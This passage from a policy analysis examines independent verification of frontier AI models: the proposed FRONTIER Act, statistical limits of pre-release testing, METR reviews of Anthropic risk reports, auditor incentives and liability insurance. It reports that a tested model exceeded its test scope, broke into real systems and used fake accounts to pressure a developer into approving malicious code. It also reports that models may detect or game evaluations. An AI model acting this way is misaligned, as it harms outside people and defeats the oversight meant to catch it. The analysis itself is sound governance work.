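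An IVO would recommend corrections, the developer would describe what it had done or planned to do in response, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether that was enough. It could not veto a release. The bill lists fines for refusing access or failing to respond, but not for rejecting a recommendation. Regulations under the bill would have to specify when corrective action is mandatory, so the final system could be stricter. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order.

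### How an IVO would gain and lose its license

The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would issue the licenses. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and benchmarks, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend and check corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licenses.

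The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
- Its methods had become obsolete.
- It had failed to meet its legal duties as an IVO.

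The rule on verified models has an exception. An IVO could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure occurred because the developer had not made that correction. In the pathogen example, an IVO that reported the two failures and proposed a suitable fix would keep its license, while one that overlooked them could lose its business. This gives IVOs a strong reason to record the problems they find.

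Apart from losing their licenses, IVOs would face few consequences. The bill would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Its section on verification sets fines for developers but none for IVOs. Much would therefore depend on whether the Under Secretary was willing to revoke a license, perhaps when only one or two other organizations could take over the work. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's results.

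The conflict-of-interest rules are less complete. Regulations would have to require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to check that their staff and leaders are independent. The official who signed each report would certify that the IVO had no conflicts of interest, but the bill leaves the definition of a conflict to the regulations. The bill is more specific about the simpler compliance audit of large developers, which has the same rules on financial interests and fees as the Illinois audit. It would make sense to apply at least those rules to IVOs, because their judgments matter more.

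### The case for competition, and the bill's prospects

King's main argument for IVOs is that they could change their methods without waiting for Congress. They could also hire former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes. An IVO with a reputation for slow, expensive or incompetent work would lose customers, and one that did biased or shoddy work would risk its license.

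Competition for customers would probably make IVOs faster and cheaper. It is less likely to make them stricter, because the developer chooses the IVO and may prefer a lenient one. The license requirements would therefore have to ensure that the checks are rigorous.

The small number of customers would also limit competition. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and asks, in discussing OpenAI's plan, why the government should build a private assessment industry for so few. The US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to handle. With only about five developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves and would not depend on fees from the companies. Supporters of IVOs could reply that the government would struggle to hire the experts, or that the number of models will grow. Khan accepts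 that combining government and private assessment might be reasonable if the workload increased.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws at issue, but King describes the limit as covering new state laws, so it is uncertain whether the Illinois audits would survive.

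The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and, as of September, no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. According to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, new language on containing AI systems. Other AI bills had stalled even after committee approval. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

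If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). That may help the bill's Democratic sponsors get a vote, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican support to override a veto.

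### Would these designs turn into self-regulation?

Thomas argues that proposals like these become an SRO once they are specific. The FRONTIER Act best supports this claim. Its IVOs would be private bodies that choose the tests, with developers paying them and a government department supervising them.

The resemblance would be stronger because IVOs would need a common standard. Suppose one IVO required safeguards to survive a week of expert attacks and another required only two days. A developer that failed the first test could switch to the second IVO. To prevent this, the Under Secretary would have to set a minimum, and the bill requires regulations on minimum standards for assessments. The minimum would need updating, and many of the people who know enough to do that work for developers. If the government simply adopted tests from the Frontier Model Forum, developers would in effect be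 writing their own rules.

An SRO, however, has industry representatives on its board and can punish its members. An IVO would have to show it was independent of the industry to get a license, and could only report a violation to the authorities. The bill's supporters could also answer that CAISI can supply the shared tests. King suggests this arrangement, with CAISI supplying methods and other officials handling licensing and enforcement. It would work only if Congress gave CAISI enough money to keep up with the developers.

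OpenAI could reply that its evaluator would be a government office in which no company had a vote, but Khan's worry about tests that developers help to write still applies. The companies could have much of the influence Thomas would give them, without the independent governors and recorded votes that would let outsiders see how they used it.

Anthropic's framework could move closer to an SRO if lawmakers adopted one of its funding ideas, a common industry fund to pay evaluators. Someone would have to manage the fund and choose which evaluators to pay. If the developers did this, they would have created part of an SRO, but if the agency did it, the result would be closer to an ordinary regulator that charges fees.

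Thomas is right that each design needs someone to write common tests, with help from people who understand the models, but developers can give that help without having a vote.

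## What can a check before release establish?

Competent checkers could disagree even if they used the same tests. Two teams can reach opposite findings about the same model if one tries harder to bring out the behavior being tested, tests a different version, draws a different conclusion from the same score or sees more of the developer's records. When a model scores close to the pass mark, chance alone can lead them to opposite findings.

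### A score close to the pass mark

In a hypothetical example, a standard requires extra safeguards if a model solves more than half of a set of dangerous-capability tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The examiner gives the model 100 tasks and it solves 54. The developer gives it another 100 of the same kind and it solves 46. The examiner says the model needs the safeguards, and the developer disagrees.

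Each score estimates the share of all tasks of that kind that the model would solve. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of test tasks solved and n is the number of test tasks. For 54 out of 100, the margin is just under 10 percentage points, so the range is roughly 44% to 64%. The developer's range is roughly 36% to 56%. Both ranges include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model's true success rate is above or below 50%. The two results are also compatible with each other, since a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would solve 54 or more tasks in about a quarter of such tests, and 46 or fewer about as often.

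Adding tasks narrows the range slowly. With about 600 independent tasks, the margin is 4 points, so a model whose true rate is 54% would give a range that excludes 50% only about half the time. To exclude 50% four times out of five, a tester would need about 1,200 tasks.

The tasks also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Suppose the 100 tasks fall into ten groups of ten similar ones, so a model that solves one task in a group tends to solve the others. If the correlation within each group is 0.3, the 100 tasks give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 19 points.

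A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so repeated runs would show how well it does on those 100 tasks on average, but not how well it does on other tasks. Repetition can establish the score if the standard names a fixed set of tasks, but a standard about hacking ability in general needs new ones. The standard should also specify whether a model passes when the range of plausible scores includes the pass mark. Otherwise, whoever hears the dispute will have to decide.

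### How hard the tester tries

The margin of error accounts only for chance. Suppose the examiner let the model attempt each task ten times and counted any success, while the developer allowed one attempt. A task that the model solves on 30% of attempts would count as solved about 97% of the time in the examiner's test and 30% in the developer's, even though neither team had made a mistake. Better prompts, more time to reason, software tools and further training can cause similar differences.

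A high score shows that a model can do the tasks tested, provided it didn't cheat. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a different prompt. A developer hoping to avoid extra safeguards has little reason to keep looking for that prompt.

Measurements of real models can be less precise than the scores in the example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a standard had required extra safeguards for time horizons of 24 hours or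 more, METR could not have said with confidence whether the model needed them.

That interval may be too narrow. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, METR takes the average time of the people who completed a task and treats it as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 16 hours into anything from about 7 to 37. But the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Tests like METR's are therefore better at showing how fast models are improving than at deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold.

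### Which version, and with which safeguards

Testers often study a version of the model that no customer will use. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

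Testers normally measure hacking ability with the safeguards off, so the result is poor evidence of what a Fable 5 customer could do. Without disputing anything AISI observed, a developer could fairly object that the tested version was not the one on sale. But someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, so the version AISI tested may be the right one for judging how well the developer must protect the weights.

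The number of runs also limits what a check can establish. Nine out of 43 is about 21%, but if the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. At a rate of 21%, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety than a failure is of danger, because models sometimes detect a test or learn to game it. AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training, or the models could have detected that they were being evaluated.

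### From a score to an estimate of harm

Even if the examiner and the developer repeat their tests under identical conditions and agree on a score of 54%, they could still disagree about what it means. To carry out an attack, a criminal group needs people, money and time as well as a capable model, and the tasks in the test may be easier or harder than the steps of a real attack. The 50% pass mark is also a guess about the score at which the danger begins.

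The problem is worse for loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, thinks developers' claims about this risk are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and should publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then try the same methods, and outside scientists could judge whether the investigators did good work. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public can't tell whether different companies evaluate risks consistently.

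Anthropic's argument about its own models includes many judgements of likelihood. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers the danger from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. Its eight main claims include that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from some other kinds of misalignment.

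Two careful readers can agree with every such claim and still differ widely about the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, and a report calls each one unlikely. If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 5%, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000. If the other takes it to mean 20%, the chance is 1 in 125, or 64 times as high.

Tests can also become too easy to be useful. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, its results no longer show whether a model has just become capable of the work or is far better at it. This has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research and development, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report. Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the commentary.

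In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer and an experienced evaluator can therefore agree that a model is safe enough while disagreeing about whether it meets a written standard. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, and a change like that can alter a model's status even if the model stays the same.

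### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review published on 20 October, covers the misalignment section of the August report. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. The reviewers say they made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

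Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. They agreed mainly because they thought the models probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever aims the models had. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited capabilities will get weaker with each more capable model, so the finding doesn't automatically apply to the next release.

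Jurkovic and colleagues disagreed with Anthropic about the strength of its case, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. If those methods would have given the same answer for a more dangerous model, they provide little reassurance about this one.

Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the public version left out. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring, the systems it uses to catch models misbehaving, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In its June framework, Anthropic had proposed that someone reading only the public version of a risk report should judge the overall risk similarly to someone with all the information. The August report may have met that test, since the reviewers also thought the risk was low.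 But a public reader would have trusted the monitoring too much, and monitoring will matter more once the models' limited abilities are no longer the main reason to think the risk is low.

A regulator could record the October review as either a pass or a failure, depending on whether the standard required the risk to be low or required the developer to show that it is low. METR would tentatively say that the risk is low, but would say that the developer has not shown this.

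METR had made the same distinction in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it said the evidence in the report was inadequate. Part of Anthropic's argument rested on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the lack of detail in the answer options. It also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

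Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It changed its mind because of evidence from after the release, namely its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. A checker working before release would not have had the second piece of evidence.

### What the checker may see

METR has since gained much more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company said evaluators needed expertise and independence, and that it wanted them to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. It is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The October reviewers had started under the older terms and did not have this access.

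METR's November work went further, drawing on a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data from Anthropic. METR also used this material to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

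METR's deeper access did not remove the uncertainty. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. The deeper access also made METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check, because the November team had to leave out most of its best evidence. The October reviewers had published everything they wanted to, but they had seen only one document. A government supervisor with the right to read the unredacted version could check METR's reasoning on the public's behalf.

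Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make clear what a reader has to assume in order to trust an audit's conclusions. The lowest level involves a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels cost more, so a regulator could ask for a low level for a minor update and a higher one for a model with new and dangerous abilities.

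On this way of thinking, a reader of METR's October review has to assume that Anthropic's internal report was accurate and complete, because the reviewers had no other internal evidence to check it against. That assumption can be wrong even when the developer is honest. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' hacking tests for cases in which a model had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe. An auditor given only the results of the first search would have missed the fourth incident.

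Google would limit auditors to standard documents such as model cards, partly to prevent leaks of intellectual property. An auditor with only those documents would probably not have seen the examples that changed METR's mind about monitoring. Anthropic's framework allows deeper access and would also require evaluators to say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered.

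### What 30 days allows

The June executive order and Hassabis's plan both give testers up to 30 days with a model. In that time, a team that has its tests ready can run automated tests thousands of times, have experts attack the safeguards, read the developer's records and interview staff. In one pilot assessment with a four-week window, METR examined the risk from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

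The tests take longer to build. Suppose a tester wants 100 new tasks that each take a skilled person 16 hours, and has three people attempt each one to establish how hard it is. The attempts would take 4,800 hours, which is a month's work for 30 people, about the size of CAISI's whole staff. The tester would have to finish this work before the model arrived. Uplift studies with laboratory work would also be hard to fit in before release, because testers have to recruit people and wait for them to complete the experiments.

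A month is also too short to rule out rare failures. If a tester makes 3,000 attempts and the safeguards hold every time, then at the usual 95% confidence level the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that received a million similar requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. This estimate assumes that users behave like the testers, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Amazon reported a jailbreak in Fable 5 within days of its launch, despite thousands of hours of testing beforehand.

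Evidence from real use fills some of these gaps. In a separate review of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developer's work, METR (2026) based some of its confidence on the weeks the model had already spent in public use. A checker could gather such evidence by granting a provisional pass that limits the release to a small group of customers at first and requires another review after a set period, though those customers would still bear some of the risk.

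### Which standards a checker can verify now

Checkers can already verify some standards reliably, especially those about what a developer has done.

| Standard | How to check it | How far to trust the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its published procedures | Compare records and staff accounts with the procedures | Reliable if the procedures are specific and the checker chooses the records |
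| The developer ran the required tests | Inspect the logs and repeat a sample | Reliable |
| Security measures are in place | Inspect the systems and try to break in | Reliable for the listed measures, but no proof that a thief would fail |
| The model scores below a set limit | Run an agreed test under fixed conditions | Reliable when the score is far from the limit |
| The safeguards withstand a particular attack | Repeat the attack for a set time | Reliable for that attack, weak for new ones |
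| The remaining risk is acceptable | Weigh all the evidence | A judgement |

Such checks can catch important mistakes. In its May review, METR noticed that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing response as a "no". Anyone with the survey data could confirm this, so an appeal body would not need to weigh one expert's opinion against another's.

To check security measures and safeguards, the checker has to test the running system as well as read about it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which the company had not noticed earlier. An audit that only confirmed the classifier existed would have missed the gap, but sending the live system a few requests it should have blocked might have revealed it.

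Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on values, so two checkers who agree on the chance of a catastrophe might still disagree about how much risk the public should bear in return for a useful model. The FRONTIER Act sets no maximum risk and leaves the IVO to weigh the risk against the benefits. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could easily confirm that a developer had failed to publish a required evaluation. It would be much harder to decide whether the evaluator had enough time and access, or whether a risk was "significant". A legislature could make these judgements more consistent by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe, but checkers would still have no agreed way to measure whether a model was below it.

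## Can auditors be independent of the developers who pay them?

Auditors find it hard to stay independent when the company they audit chooses them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. Developers would pick and pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and Google's plan. The companies that signed the White House accord are already hiring theirs.

The main pressure on auditors comes from wanting developers to hire them again. A developer that hires its own auditor can switch to a firm with an easier test, just as it could when choosing between independent verification organizations (IVOs). The stricter firm then has to relax its methods or lose customers, even if neither firm has written anything false. If a model that passed the easier test later helps someone make a pathogen, the victims suffer most of the harm, while the lenient auditor risks only its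 reputation and perhaps its license.

Illinois bars developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, but the auditor still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that bundled mortgages into investments chose and paid the agencies that rated them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), describes how these banks shopped for favorable ratings, which pushed competing agencies to be lenient. Investors relied on the ratings, and many lost heavily when homeowners stopped paying.

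*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that found signs of this bias. Within a single credit rating agency, Griffin and Tang compared the team that rated bundles of debt for clients with the team that monitored those ratings afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

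Later reforms did not change the basic arrangement. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to upfront payment, but issuers could still choose which agency to use. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The same researchers tested such a reform on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the plant and the state pollution board.

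The system's rules already included strong safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

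The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these private audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
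- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%.

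Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at those in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the authors' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution; the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings,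 the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped on its own. Some false reporting continued under the new system, but Gujarat adopted the approach statewide in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random.

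### What carries over to frontier AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that the same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed. If that is true of AI evaluators, choosing honest ones is not enough while the developer can replace them. Gujarat's old rules also show that certification and rotation achieve little if nobody checks the auditors' work.

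The market for AI evaluation is much smaller than the audit market in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment and had hundreds of plants to audit. With only about five frontier developers, an evaluator that loses one client loses about a fifth of its possible customers, so it is under more pressure to please each one. Random assignment would also offer less protection, because a developer could build good relations with all three or four qualified evaluators and not mind which one it got. If only one of them had expertise in pathogens, that work could not be assigned at random.

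Re-checking would be easier to organize. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, five audits a year would lead to about one re-check, and a supervisor could re-check all five.

Re-checks would work for only some parts of an AI audit, though. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. A second AI evaluator could similarly repeat a sample of tests or an attack on the safeguards. It couldn't measure the remaining risk of a catastrophe this way, so a regulator would have no sound basis for paying evaluators for judging that risk accurately. Paying them for reproducible test results might help, but it could also encourage them to choose tests that are easy to reproduce.

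AI evaluators also depend on developers for access to models, internal records and staff. An evaluator that takes no fee may still soften a report to be invited back. A legal right of access would solve this problem, but a central fund would not.

The plants in Gujarat also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the pollution board had cut off utilities to about 10% of them at least once in the year before the experiment. By contrast, an auditor's report under the White House accord goes to the company's own board committee, so even an honest one might have little effect.

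### Remedies for evaluator shopping

Anthropic calls it "evaluator shopping" when a developer looks for the evaluator that will ask the least of it and judge it most generously. Anthropic suggests that government agencies should rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also lists safeguards against other sources of bias.

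Random assignment stops the developer from choosing a lenient evaluator or dropping a strict one. But if the fee is too low to cover a thorough audit, the evaluator still has to skip some of the work, as auditors did in Gujarat.

Under **pooled funding**, evaluators are not paid by the developers they judge. Anthropic suggests using government money or a common industry fund. Duflo and colleagues, writing about audits of industrial plants, argue that a central fund would probably not work on its own, because plants that could still choose their auditor would keep shopping for a favorable one. Pooled funding and ending developers' choice of evaluator therefore need to be adopted together.

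At present, a reputation for leniency may win evaluators more work. Public ratings would reward them for rigor instead. But an agency that rated evaluators only on their published reasoning could penalize them for a developer's redactions. METR, for example, had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November work on Anthropic. The agency would need to read the unredacted reports before issuing ratings.

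**Licensing** keeps out unqualified evaluators and gives the rest a license they can lose. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, rely on the government's power to revoke IVOs' licenses. Weil replies that the government would need experts able to second-guess the IVOs' technical judgments, and would then have little reason to outsource the work. This slightly overstates the problem, because re-checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than doing them all. With about five developers, however, the reduction would be modest.

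**Cooling-off periods** make evaluators' staff wait before taking a job with a developer, so that they are less tempted to please a future employer. The wait is a heavy burden in such a small field, because the same people often work for both evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research and later worked on safety at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In November, after Balesni had left, OpenAI chose Apollo as one of its outside assessors. A long waiting period could discourage people like Balesni from becoming evaluators.

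Freedom to publish prevents a developer from suppressing an unfavorable review and hiring someone else. Anthropic would generally let evaluators publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. These terms are more generous than those of METR's October review, which Anthropic had the right to veto.

### Google's case for confidential audits

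Google prefers audits that use limited documents and produce confidential reports. These limits would protect trade secrets and security findings, and Google expects a standard set of documents to make audits more consistent.

Evaluators could still leak confidential material even if published reports were redacted. Anthropic would forbid them to copy or keep such material, and would require anyone with sensitive access to have correspondingly strong security. These rules would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and giving evaluators more access would increase what an intruder could steal from them.

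If every auditor had to read the same standard documents, developers couldn't shop for one who offered to read less. But the developer writes many of those documents, and an auditor who can't ask for others has to trust the developer's choice of what to include.

Google would also let a developer respond to findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report. Fixing problems early is good for safety, but the final report should still list the problems that the developer corrected. Otherwise, the industry body could not distinguish a careful developer from one that waited for its auditor to find them.

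Google's preference for established audit firms helps independence in one way, because a large firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose an AI developer, while a small specialist may not survive the loss. But large firms may want to sell the developer other services. US law restricts such sales by the auditors of companies' accounts, and an AI body could adopt a similar rule. Google's paper doesn't explain how to stop a developer from choosing the most lenient firm, though the industry body would receive every report and so could compare the firms.

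### Liability insurers as verifiers

Weil would require every frontier developer to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the developer's safety or hire specialists to do so. The insurer would have a financial reason to judge the risk accurately, because it would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the customer if it set the premium too high.

The insurer's money would be at risk throughout the policy, so it would have a reason to keep monitoring the developer. It could also require repairs as a condition of coverage. A new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe.

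Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies the safety of electrical goods and many other products. Manufacturers pay UL for its tests, yet people trust its mark. But Weil points out that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who backed its creation in 1894 because they had to pay when electrical faults burned buildings down.

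Weil thinks manufacturers can pay for the tests today because the people a faulty product would hurt are usually their customers, who want strict tests. But a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the frontier model's developer. Weil therefore prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. It rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys.

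The insurer's incentive depends on whether victims can win compensation. Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers can't price AI risks without clear rules on liability, which only governments can provide. Victims may also struggle to prove which model an attacker used, or that the attack would have failed without it. If few claims succeeded, premiums for a dangerous model could stay low.

Weil concedes that the scheme would not work by itself for the worst catastrophes, because no private insurer could pay for them. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurer has $20 billion available for claims. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. The insurer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million, or 2% of the total, and it would have little financial reason to care about the other 98%.

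For these extreme risks, Weil would keep direct public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as the operators of US nuclear reactors do. After a near miss, courts could also award punitive damages based on the size of the disaster the developer had risked.

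Weil also argues that insurers would reduce extreme risks indirectly, because better containment, monitoring and protection against theft help prevent both small and huge losses. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since a containment failure caused a real but limited loss, and the same kind of failure could lead to something much worse. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons. A model could go years without helping anyone make a pathogen and then contribute to a single enormous disaster, with no smaller claims to warn the insurer.

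### The employees who deal with evaluators

Even if someone else chose and paid the evaluator, the people answering its questions would still work for the developer, which could dismiss them. On 1 October, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Another, Balesni, had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

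OpenAI said that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI has not published the details.

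The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it as the work went on. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

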